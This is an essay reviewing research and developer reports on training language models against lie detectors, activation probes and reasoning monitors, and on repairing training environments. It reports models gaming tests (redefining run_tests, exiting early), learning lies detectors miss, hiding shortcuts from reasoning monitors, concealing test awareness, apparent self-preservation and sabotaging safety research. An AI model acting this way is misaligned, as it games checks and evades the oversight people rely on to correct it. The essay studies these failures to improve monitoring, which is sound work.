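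The 70% figure is surprisingly high. Suppose a detector caught a share t of lies and missed the rest at random. A lie would then earn, on average,

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which exceeds the 1 point for a truthful answer only if t is below one third. Against a detector that caught 65% of lies, lying would earn about 0.05 points and honesty would earn 1. Models trained with such detectors lied most of the time anyway, so they must have learned which lies the detector missed. The actual rewards came from a reward model fitted to the labellers' choices, so this calculation is approximate, but the gap between 33% and 70% is too wide for that to explain easily.

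High detector accuracy didn't remove the incentive to lie either. At every level of accuracy below 100%, an undetected lie still received the highest reward, so the honest models had failed to find the best available policy. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn to reward them highly. When they used a stronger reward model with access to the true rewards, the trained models generally lied more at the same detector accuracy. Some of the honesty therefore came from a weak reward model, which a company would normally try to improve.

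It is unclear how the threshold would move in larger models. Cundy and Gleave found that detectors get more accurate as models grow, but they expect larger models to learn about a detector's gaps from fewer examples. Their comparison of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

#### Accuracy before training and accuracy under pressure

A detector's accuracy before training can also be a poor guide to how it will perform later. *Steering RL Training* (2025) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. The environment checked each solution by calling run_tests(), which the model could redefine so that every solution passed. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps without any intervention, it cheated on 79% of test problems.

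A penalty based on a probe seemed to work very well. The probe was right about 80% of the time during training, and none of its three runs learned to cheat. Runs with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time ended with 15% cheating on average, but all of that cheating came from one of the three runs. The post stresses that individual runs vary too much for one to be informative.

Wong and colleagues continued the project with ten runs per condition and 400 steps, and the ranking reversed. Most runs with a probe penalty ended in cheating, while simulated monitors with 90% or even 70% accuracy did as well or better.

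The two studies probably got different results because their probes were fitted to different data. The probe in *Steering RL Training* was fitted to examples of the exact hack. Wong and colleagues fitted their standard probe to other datasets, as a developer would have to do before knowing what the hack was. When they fitted a probe to examples of the hack from three earlier runs, it suppressed cheating again. But a developer can make such a probe only after finding the hack, and by then could usually close the loophole instead.

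Their biography task shows how a general probe can fail. The model earned points for detail, accuracy and overall quality, and learned to invent facts because the extra detail raised its score more than the errors lowered it. The probe caught 68% of the invented material in its own training data, but only about 30% of what the model invented as fabrication became more common.

AI judges had the same problem. Wong and colleagues compared four judges that performed similarly on a benchmark before training. During training, the more capable judges lost less of their accuracy. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse, so a more elaborate monitor isn't necessarily more robust.

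### How far the model may move

Most reinforcement learning for language models includes some limit on how far training can take the model from where it started. The quantity to maximise is then

reward − β × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ from those of a reference model, and β sets how much each unit of difference costs. With a large β, a model can adopt a strange new way of lying only if it pays well enough to cover the cost.

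Cundy and Gleave varied β while using a detector that caught about 70% of lies. As β rose, the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero. Below a β of 0.05, around 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At the lowest setting, the model answered every question with one stilted template instead of a normal reply. β made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

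A strong limit therefore partly made up for a weak detector. The limit also depends on an honest reference model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been trained for honesty before the experiment. If a company's starting model already deceived people, the limit would keep the trained model close to that behaviour. Cundy and Gleave also doubt whether their settings are practical for frontier reasoning models, since developers have been training these with ever smaller values of β.

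Training on a fixed collection of answers also limits exploration. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the model generates none of its own during training. Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detector accuracies. Their rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, much as it would if the models lied about as often as the labellers preferred lies.

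This suggests that DPO produced mostly honest models because it was bad at finding lies the detector would miss. A model that never tries out its own answers can't discover which lies get past the detector. The same limitation may explain why DPO tends to do worse than reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer who chooses it for safety should expect to lose some performance.

Wong and colleagues used a KL limit in all of their runs, and many of their models still evaded the monitor. A penalty of half the reward for a correct solution did not reduce cheating. The models kept cheating and took the penalty instead of learning to evade the monitor, so a small penalty can leave the tool working without fixing the model. When the penalty was twice the reward and scaled with the probe's score, 40% of the runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers while the probe's readings fell. A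 large penalty can therefore damage both the model and the tool.

### Whether honest work pays

Wong and colleagues replaced some of their programming problems with easier ones to test whether models cheat less when they can get more reward without cheating. On the hard set, where the untrained model solved 20% of problems, every unmonitored run learned to cheat. On the easy set, where it solved 49%, 60% of unmonitored runs learned to cheat, and those that did started about 70 steps later on average. Runs with a probe or judge penalty also cheated less often on the easy set.

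Easier problems might only have delayed the cheating, so Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps. They saw little change. They lacked the resources to extend the other runs.

Rewarding honesty more doesn't always make a model honest, though. In their medical task, a patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and only 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong, but it still learned to side with the patient. Agreeing is easier to learn than correct diagnosis, which takes medical knowledge that a small model may not have.

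Wong and colleagues then combined several changes, including easier problems, a lower threshold for flagging answers, a more capable judge, and using the probe for screening instead of penalties. In the medical task, these changes reduced agreement with mistaken patients by about 23 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the faulty incentive. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced fabrication by 86 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The changes therefore transferred well for judges but unevenly for probes. Across their experiments, no method fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance.

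#### Feature rewards

The most encouraging result for training on probes comes from a task where the model could easily behave honestly. Prasad and colleagues, at Goodfire, asked the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. One pair of probes found factual claims in each answer and flagged those that were probably false. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. A second pair of probes graded its retractions and corrections, and those grades served as the training reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had access to web search, produced the labels used to train all four probes.

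The main result, 58% fewer hallucinations, is for the trained model combined with a system that corrects it as it writes. When a probe flags a claim, the system samples 32 responses, picks the one with the best grade and inserts it into the answer. Of the 58 points, 35 come from the effect of these insertions on the rest of the answer, since a model that has just corrected one error goes on to make fewer. Another 13 come from the corrections and retractions themselves, and the remaining 10 come from the model making fewer false claims without inserted corrections. The original model, without the additional training, hallucinated about 30% less when given the same probes and inserted corrections.

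Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had found a shortcut to scoring well. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Its scores on standard benchmarks also stayed close to the original model's. But the evaluation used the same grader, Gemini, and much of the same procedure that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini systematically marks some kind of false claim as true, the probes could have learned to reward such claims, and the evaluation would have missed the problem. The team audited a sample of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

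Over 360 steps, the model learned to write better corrections instead of text that misleads a frozen probe. This was one of the easier tests of whether training produces honesty or evasion, because the model could always earn a reasonable reward by retracting a claim it was unsure of. Prasad and colleagues accept that more optimisation might change the result. Their summary also says that changing behaviour turned out to be far easier than changing representations, but the experiment doesn't support that comparison. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, so changes to the trained model's own representations couldn't raise its reward.

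Developers still have a strong financial reason to try such methods. Probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and the team estimates that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000 for the same steps.

### Whether the tool still works afterwards

Even if training makes a model honest, a developer will want to use the probe again on the next version. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured what happens to probes when a model trains on them and when it trains on something else. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, generate five replies to each toxic online comment. Either a probe or an ordinary text classifier picked the least and most toxic replies, and the model learned from these pairs through DPO.

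After the training, they tested probes that had played no part in it. Some dated from before the training, and they fitted new ones to the trained model. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What chose the training pairs | Toxic replies after training | AUC of earlier held-out probes | AUC of freshly fitted probes |
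|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three methods reduced toxicity from a starting rate of 23%. Surprisingly, the probes performed worst when the model was trained on the text classifier, which does not use the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's choices encourages the model to preserve the features that the probe reads.

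Training with the classifier also left the fewest toxic replies, so a less reassuring explanation is that the remaining ones may have been subtle and hard for any probe to detect. In that case, the training only removed the cases the probes were good at catching, as a repair can. Either way, a method that keeps the probe out of training, as audit-informed fixes do, can still make the probe less useful.

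The evidence is thin, however, because Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies. They also say they can't tell whether the probe-trained model had stopped representing toxic content or was just leaving it out of its replies.

In another experiment, Wehner and Fritz added a probe's score to the training loss as a penalty. Training on toxic comments raised the model's rate of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it, while a newly fitted probe reached 0.973. They think the penalty lowered the probe's scores for toxic and harmless replies alike but mostly kept the replies in the same order. A developer who kept the old threshold would then miss more toxic replies but could recover much of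 the accuracy by resetting it.

Cundy and Gleave found something similar in their deceptive models. Most of the lies scored just low enough to pass the detector, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms. The detector used the original model's activations on the text, so the result reflects how the lies were worded and doesn't show whether the trained model's own activations had changed.

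Prasad and colleagues tested their reward probes on the trained model's activations and found them as good at choosing successful corrections as they were with the original model's activations. That comparison comes from a single training run, and the frozen copy had removed any direct incentive for the model to interfere with the probes.

Wong and colleagues ran their probes on the model as it trained and found that a probe can degrade even when the model behaves well. Probes fitted to the hack kept cheating from taking over, including in runs with a new ordering of the training data. But in those runs, the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, purely because the model's activations had changed. When they repeated the runs that had supplied the probe's examples, the score didn't shift. A developer who saw only the low cheating rate in the new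 runs would have no reason to suspect that the probe had become unreliable.

Their results with AI judges also suggest that training against one tool can make held-out tools less accurate. In three runs, the judge that supplied the penalty lost 43 points of accuracy. Three other judges that weren't used in training lost 34, 33 and 30 points on the same answers. The model had learned to write answers that fooled judges in general, or at least judges of this quality.

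Some research, such as that of Bailey and colleagues and of Gupta and Jenner, was designed mainly to defeat activation monitors. Wehner and Fritz report that some of these monitors failed when models were trained against them, while others kept working.

### The missing repair arm

All of these experiments use an audit tool's output in training, as a penalty, a reward, a filter or a way to choose training pairs. None includes a condition where people use an audit's findings to repair the same fault and then retest the tool.

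The nearest substitute is a baseline in the two Qwen coding studies, where researchers trained the model in an environment without the loophole. A perfect repair would achieve the same thing if the company also restarted training. In *Steering RL Training*, these models cheated about 0% of the time. A penalty from a monitor that was always correct prevented cheating equally well, and the penalized models solved slightly more problems than the ones trained without the loophole. The post has no firm explanation for that difference. The result suggests that a penalty need not be worse than a repair if the monitor makes no mistakes, so the case for repairs depends on how the two compare when the tool is imperfect.

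The baseline isn't enough to settle that comparison. The researchers knew about the loophole because they had built it, whereas engineers working from an audit have to infer the cause from flagged answers and may get it wrong. Both studies also use the baseline to judge how often models cheat and how well they code. To learn whether repairs corrupt audit tools less than training against them does, they would also have to measure the probe's accuracy on the repaired models.

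While OpenAI was training its frontier model, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. The team noticed each hack and patched the bugs that allowed it, and the rate of hacking then fell steeply. But there was no parallel run that penalized the same two hacks instead of patching the bugs. OpenAI's chart also counts only the hacks that at least one of two monitors caught, so it would look the same if the model had switched to hacks that neither could detect.

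A direct test could start from one model that has learned to cheat and that a probe has flagged. Researchers would train one group of copies with the probe's score as a penalty. For another group, engineers who don't know the loophole would see the flagged answers, change the environment or the data, and continue training for the same number of steps. The researchers would measure the true rate of cheating in both groups, then how much of the remaining cheating the original probe and a held-out tool of a different kind could catch. Each group would need many runs, given how much results changed between three runs and ten in the Qwen studies. The test would also need several teams of engineers, since some will diagnose the fault better than others. Until someone runs such a test, controlled experiments can estimate c and h for penalties, but not for human repairs of the same fault.

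## Developers' reports of accidental penalties and deliberate repairs

Developers haven't published that test for frontier models either. But Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to a reward signal, and Google and OpenAI have repaired training environments after catching models misbehaving. These cases involve much larger models and longer training than most of the experiments above, but they are mostly uncontrolled, and outsiders depend on what each developer chose to measure and publish.

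### Google's shortcut penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

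Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Whether the model took fewer shortcuts depends on what the 11.2% and 36.4% are percentages of.

Suppose the percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took. Out of every 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, the model would have mentioned 888 and left 112 unmentioned. A 61% fall in mentioned shortcuts leaves 346. If those make up 63.6% of the new total, the total is about 545, of which 198 are unmentioned. The model would then have taken little more than half as many shortcuts as before, but left more of them unmentioned.

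If these figures are instead shares of all the tasks the model attempted, unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to 364 per 1,000 tasks, an increase of 252. The penalty would then have increased the total unless the model had started with at least 413 open shortcuts per 1,000 tasks, since 61% of 413 is about 252.

Unmentioned shortcuts became more common on both readings, so the penalty caused at least some obfuscation. How much it reduced shortcut-taking is much less certain, because the first reading implies a large reduction and the second may imply none.

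Some of the rise could also have happened without any new hiding. On the first reading, if the open shortcuts had fallen to 346 and the unmentioned ones had stayed at 112, the unmentioned share would still have risen from 11% to 24%. Only the rest of the rise, from 24% to 36%, requires additional hidden shortcuts. A reasoning monitor that caught every open shortcut and no others would have caught 89% of shortcuts before the penalty and 64% after it.

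The result resembles what Baker, Huizinga and colleagues deliberately produced in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, the full paper on OpenAI's penalty experiment. Levy's objection to that experiment is weaker in Google's case if Google's penalty also covered the model's actions, as its purpose suggests.

### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic accidentally gave reward functions access to its models' reasoning, so rewards may have depended on what the models wrote there. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases among Claude models.

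The earliest case involved Claude Opus 4, in 2025. It seems to have resulted more from unclear priorities than from a bug, since Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid training against the reasoning. Anthropic's (2025) pilot sabotage risk report for the model describes the case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that report externally, and Redwood Research credits both with clarifying the matter.

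In Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. A separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. Anthropic disclosed this second error in April 2026 in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which has a section on the risks of contamination and "Goodharting".

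These percentages measure how much reasoning was exposed to the reward function, not how the models changed. Exposure does no harm if the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, but even a few exposed episodes could matter if it affects the reward strongly. Redwood Research thinks that even the error below 0.01% could plausibly have affected behaviour, because it came at the end of training.

A commenter on the Redwood post quotes a passage that confines an error to the parts of the training mix covering computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The commenter wonders whether the models' ability to control their reasoning differs between these tasks and software engineering. If exposure had taught a model to hide its reasoning, the effect should be strongest in the three exposed areas. The other areas would then be something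 close to a control group within a single model, though habits learned in one area can spread to others.

Comparing the affected models gives a little evidence. One of Anthropic's tests starts a model partway through a task in which it has taken small steps that compromise research, and measures how often it continues. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the later version of Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When it continued, it was also much more likely than the other two to write an output that didn't match its reasoning. The 8% error affected all three models, so the exposure alone can't explain why Mythos Preview stands out, though a more capable model might learn more from the same exposure.

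The mismatch is also mildly reassuring about the reasoning monitor, because it can catch things that are visible in the reasoning but hidden in the output.

But the reasoning clearly leaves some things out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found Mythos Preview suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing the suspicion down. A monitor reading only the reasoning could not have found this. This doesn't show that the accident caused the omission, because a model may recognise a test without needing to write about it.

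#### Greenblatt's explanation

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood post, guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, which he thinks has in effect optimised against the chain of thought. He doesn't consider the accidental exposures the main cause.

Greenblatt mainly suspects ordinary training on outputs. Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between the field where it is supposed to think and its answer to the user, and it sometimes does its thinking in the answer. Training that makes answers look good may therefore also change how the model writes when it thinks. Drori and colleagues demonstrated a similar spillover. Greenblatt also finds it plausible that the examples used to start a model off include cases where an AI has clearly reasoned without writing the reasoning down,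 and that the model picks up the habit.

He offers this as a guess, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a Claude model. If he is right, most of the problem would remain even if developers prevented every accidental exposure. The case for human repairs would also be somewhat weaker, because a repaired environment still trains the model on its outputs.

Greenblatt also distinguishes between a model's tendency to write its thoughts down and its need to do so. Training against the reasoning probably reduces the tendency on tasks the model can do without it. He doesn't expect such training to make the model much better at solving hard problems silently. So a developer who accidentally trained against the reasoning would mainly lose incidental remarks, such as a passing mention of a test or a goal. A monitor would still catch plans that the model can't carry out without writing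 them down.

#### How much a safety case depends on the reasoning

Anthropic doesn't rely heavily on readable reasoning for its conclusions about its models. In its 2026 review of the company's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR lists the evidence behind the claim that the assessment had found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals: simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of pilot use, and external testing. For this reason, Redwood Research doesn't treat the incidents as representative of Anthropic's safety work. Preserving the reasoning was not one of the company's top priorities.

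However, a similar accident could affect any of those other sources. Anthropic went on to conclude that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk and, according to Redwood Research's summary, argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. That kind of argument depends on the developer knowing which tools have stayed out of training. Through several models, Anthropic wrongly believed that the reasoning had.

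### OpenAI's accidental grading

In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later found that it had not, because some of its reinforcement learning graders, which are language models that score transcripts, had been able to read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (recorded attempts at a task).

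OpenAI found this by building a system that automatically detects such training and running it over past training runs. To look for damage, it compared grades given with and without access to the reasoning, and tracked a monitorability score over the affected stages of training. The score measures how much an overseer can learn from the reasoning. Neither check showed a clear effect. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

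Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines this evidence and mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. The reviewer says the investigation removes about 80% of the concern the news alone would have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for either measurement to detect.

The comparison of graders could miss a small effect. OpenAI found that a grader with access to the reasoning agreed with one without it about as often as two graders without access agreed when their prompts differed slightly. If small changes in the prompt alter 3% of grades, say, the reasoning could alter 1% without anyone noticing. Even 1% of the affected grades could be a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes),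 in which case up to 1.5 billion might have come under pressure.

The monitorability score could also miss a model learning to hide a particular goal. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks it down only then. Over time the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the score would stay the same. The grader would be penalizing 15 of every million trajectories. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently from an error in multiplying 1.5% by 0.1%.) The corrected figure weakens the reviewer's argument that even a tiny fraction of such a large run may exceed the training in most published experiments, but it doesn't refute it, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the scale of its training.

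OpenAI answers part of this with experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments applied pressure to more samples than any of the released models had experienced, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But OpenAI didn't test rare admissions of bad motives, which may respond to pressure at a different speed.

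The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the grading made these models suppress concerning remarks. Even if it did, a monitor would probably catch damaging actions about as well as before, because the model would still need to reason about them. But the developer would learn less about the model's motives. The developer might see bad behaviour, find nothing incriminating in the reasoning, and conclude that the model had made an honest mistake.

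OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could also inherit the habit of suppressing its reasoning, even if no grader ever read that model's reasoning. Scanning the new model's reward functions or rerunning its reinforcement learning would not reveal the source of the habit.

### How hard the exposures were to catch

Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking that they all kept the reasoning hidden. It estimates that noticing the large error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

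Simple arithmetic supports the first estimate. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. An inspector who read exactly what the reward function received, and who knew what to look for, would almost certainly have found the problem. The smaller error would have been much harder to find. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 would have only a 1% chance of including an exposed episode, and an inspector would need to read about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance.

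A better check for rare errors is to take random transcripts, alter only the reasoning, and see whether the reward changes. A computer can do this at scale. Some graders give slightly different scores when they score the same transcript again, so the check will miss effects smaller than that variation. The comparison of OpenAI's graders has the same limitation.

When a repair relies on keeping the audit tool out of the reward, developers therefore need to check that it stayed out. Suppose a company moves a test file, retrains the model and gets a clean result from its reasoning monitor. That result means much less if the new environment's reward function had access to the reasoning, because the engineers would have trained against the reasoning while believing they had made an audit-informed fix.

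### Google's policy on monitor signals

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) calls the signals from the company's monitors "a valuable flywheel for our hardening efforts", where hardening means closing loopholes in the training environments. The report also says that Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Mowshowitz quotes both passages in a review of the report.

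Google monitors both reasoning and actions, and a dedicated response team receives the alerts. For the coding model from earlier, the policy would allow engineers to move the test file after reading a flagged attempt, but would forbid them from deducting points whenever the monitor fired. The policy is the most direct statement by a developer that it prefers audit-informed fixes to training against the tool. Google's stated reason is to preserve its ability to monitor the chain of thought.

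The policy is not evidence of how well this works. Repeated hardening may leave open mostly the loopholes that the monitors miss, which is also the risk with the repair that stopped only plain tables.

Mowshowitz's impression is that policies like this have kept the pressure too weak to damage monitoring much. He adds that monitoring is getting harder anyway because models can do more without writing down their reasoning, and that indirect pressure may be contributing.

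In Mowshowitz's summary, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat a reasoning monitor when it has a motive to, although doing so somewhat worsens its performance on hard tasks. It also recognises evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models did. The worse performance on hard tasks fits an argument in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar's (2026) account of research by Google DeepMind's alignment team. They argue that written reasoning is often unfaithful on easy tasks, which a model can solve without it, but has to contain the relevant information on tasks hard enough to require it. This evidence doesn't show how Argon's reasoning would look if Google had trained against its monitors.

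Other developers say they accept the principle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies prefer, all else equal, not to train reasoning to look nice, and Shah and Farquhar describe a tentative industry consensus that readable reasoning is worth preserving. Yet all three companies exposed reasoning to the reward signal. Apart from the confusion over Opus 4, the developers seem to have intended to avoid this and failed.

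### What people found and what they changed

Published accounts of repairs are harder to use than accounts of accidental penalties. A useful account would include what the audit found, what people changed, whether they had identified the cause, and whether they then checked the result with a held-out tool. Each of the four cases below includes some of this information.

| Case | Finding | Cause | Change | Later check |
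|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's frontier coding run | Two hacks that worked in nearly all environments | Bugs in the environments | Engineers patched the bugs | Two monitors, which may share blind spots |
| OpenAI's graders | Graders could read the reasoning | Access that OpenAI had not intended | Automatic scanning of training runs | Monitorability score, and a rerun of one model |
| Gemini's apparent self-preservation | The model seemed to protect itself | Ambiguous instructions | None in Shah and Farquhar's summary | None in their summary |
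| Gemini in recognised tests | The model behaved worse when it recognised a test | It took the test to be about strategy | None in their summary | None in their summary |

OpenAI's coding run, described in the previous section, is the only one of the four in which people closed a loophole and the model's behaviour then visibly improved. The cause was clear because the team could read the buggy code and see how the hack worked, so they did not need to look at the model's activations.

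In the case of the graders, OpenAI audited its training process and then repaired it. It knew the exact cause of the problem and checked the consequences with more than one method. But the fault was in the inputs to the reward, and OpenAI found no clear misbehaviour that the repair could correct. The case is therefore more useful as an example of how to investigate a possible corruption of a tool than as evidence of how often a repair removes a disposition from a model.

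The self-preservation case comes closest to what supporters of audit-informed fixes have in mind. Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated behaviour that looked like a model trying to preserve itself, and concluded that ambiguous instructions explained it. They use the term "model forensics" for investigating whether suspicious behaviour comes from malign intent.

A penalty would have been a poor fix in this case. If Google had trained the model against a self-preservation detector, the model might have learned to interpret ambiguous instructions more cautiously, or it might have learned to avoid actions that looked like self-preservation while still misreading what people wanted. The diagnosis suggests a simpler change, writing clearer instructions, which also tests the diagnosis without using the detector. If the behaviour disappears once someone rewrites the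 instructions, the diagnosis was probably right.

The fourth case also shows how an audit can be misread. Google's researchers found that Gemini could behave worse when it recognised a test, because it treated the evaluation as a test of strategic ability. An engineer who assumed that the bad result reflected the model's usual behaviour might have tried to repair a disposition that it didn't have outside the test.

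Both Gemini cases show that people can sometimes find a cause that a score would have hidden, which is an advantage of having people make the fixes. But in their summary, Shah and Farquhar give diagnoses without describing a model that was changed and retested, so neither case shows whether the audit tool stayed accurate after a repair.

#### Repairs to training data

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that changing the data, often the obvious response to an audit, can be harder than it seems. Shah and Farquhar list a study that concluded that supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, drives Gemini's safety properties. If so, a team that repairs only the reinforcement learning environments may leave the main source of a problem unchanged.

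The natural alternative is to filter bad examples out of the fine-tuning data, but the same team studied why naive filters of this kind fail. A filter may remove the examples that most resemble the behaviour an audit found and leave others that teach the same behaviour less obviously. The engineers would then learn little from the next audit unless it covered more than the pattern they had filtered for.

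Newer tools should make repairs faster. Gram, Google DeepMind's framework for automated audits, tries to isolate the root cause of the misbehaviour it finds. Other automated agents compare a model before and after a change, so researchers can quickly see how a technique affected its behaviour. Several alignment projects at the company have already used these agents.

Fast feedback like this helps a team check a diagnosis, but it also makes it easy to keep whichever changes improve the audit result, and the team may slip from one to the other without noticing.

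### Comparing the accidents with the repairs

Google's accidental penalty produced more hidden shortcuts, whereas hacking fell steeply after OpenAI's patches. This seems to favour human repairs, but it is only one measured harm and one measured success, and the two cases involved different models, faults and measurements. Anthropic's exposures and OpenAI's accidental grading add little to the case against penalties, because there is no clear measurement of harm from Anthropic's exposures, and OpenAI found no clear effect from its grading where it looked for one.

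The accidents also differ in how strongly they penalized the reasoning. In Google's run, the penalty targeted shortcuts and also applied to reasoning that discussed them. OpenAI's graders were assessing other things, and access to the reasoning hardly changed their scores. Even if the outcome of every accident were known, the average would mix strong penalties with very weak ones, so it wouldn't predict the effect of a deliberate penalty.

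Developers also learn about accidental penalties and deliberate repairs in different ways. OpenAI found its accidental grading by scanning its training setup, and a scan can find an accident whether or not it did any harm. A repair tends to get noticed because the next audit looks better. If a repair visibly fails, the team tries something else and may never write about the failed attempt. If it hides the problem, the team sees the same clean result that a working repair would have produced.

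Opus 4.6 shows how easily this could happen. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as reporting that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated less often than Opus 4.5 did. Further analysis, inside and outside the company, indicated that the model could often tell evaluations from real use without saying so. A developer who tracked only what the model voiced would have recorded the drop, whatever caused it, as a sign that its test results had become more trustworthy.

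The two versions of Mythos Preview present the same difficulty. The earlier version continued attempts to compromise research in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%. A repair could have caused this fall, but so could general training, a better ability to recognise the test, or a shift towards sabotage that the test doesn't count. To attribute the fall to a repair, a developer would need to show what changed between the two versions and test both with a method that wasn't used to make the change.

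Longer reports don't necessarily solve this. Google's safety report on Argon is 217 pages long, and Mowshowitz welcomed its length but still found results he couldn't interpret. He also found that the report varied which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

Outside review can help, but it also has limits. Redwood Research's reviewer at first struggled to evaluate OpenAI's key claims because the draft left out crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions, but the reviewer wrote that the final post still would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively. Some of the missing evidence, such as the amount of reinforcement learning, is commercially sensitive.

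The rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is the closest any of these cases comes to a control group, but it tested an accidental penalty, not a deliberate repair. A developer could test a repair the same way by training one copy of the model in the repaired environment and another in the original, then comparing the two with a held-out tool. That would be expensive for a frontier model, and a company that believes its repair worked has little commercial reason to pay for a second copy that still has the fault.

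## Experiments on whether a fix removes the cause or hides the symptom

A clean result on the audit that prompted a repair doesn't show whether the repair removed the cause of the behaviour or only hid the symptom. If it removed the cause, the behaviour is also absent in settings that the repair didn't touch, and held-out tools no longer detect it, whereas if it hid the symptom, only the original test improves.

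Suppose the coding company moves its test file out of the model's reach and the model stops hard-coding answers. If the model still copies stored answers whenever it works on a spreadsheet, the fix closed one loophole but didn't remove the tendency to copy. Many real fixes fall between removing the cause and only hiding the symptom, because a fix can remove most of a fault but leave a part that appears only under a trigger missing from the usual tests.

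### Reward hacking that spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to cheat on coding tasks can cause much broader misbehaviour. They told models about several ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained the models in production environments where the cheats worked. One cheat was to exit the program with a success code before any test had run. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to do things the training hadn't rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious actors. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

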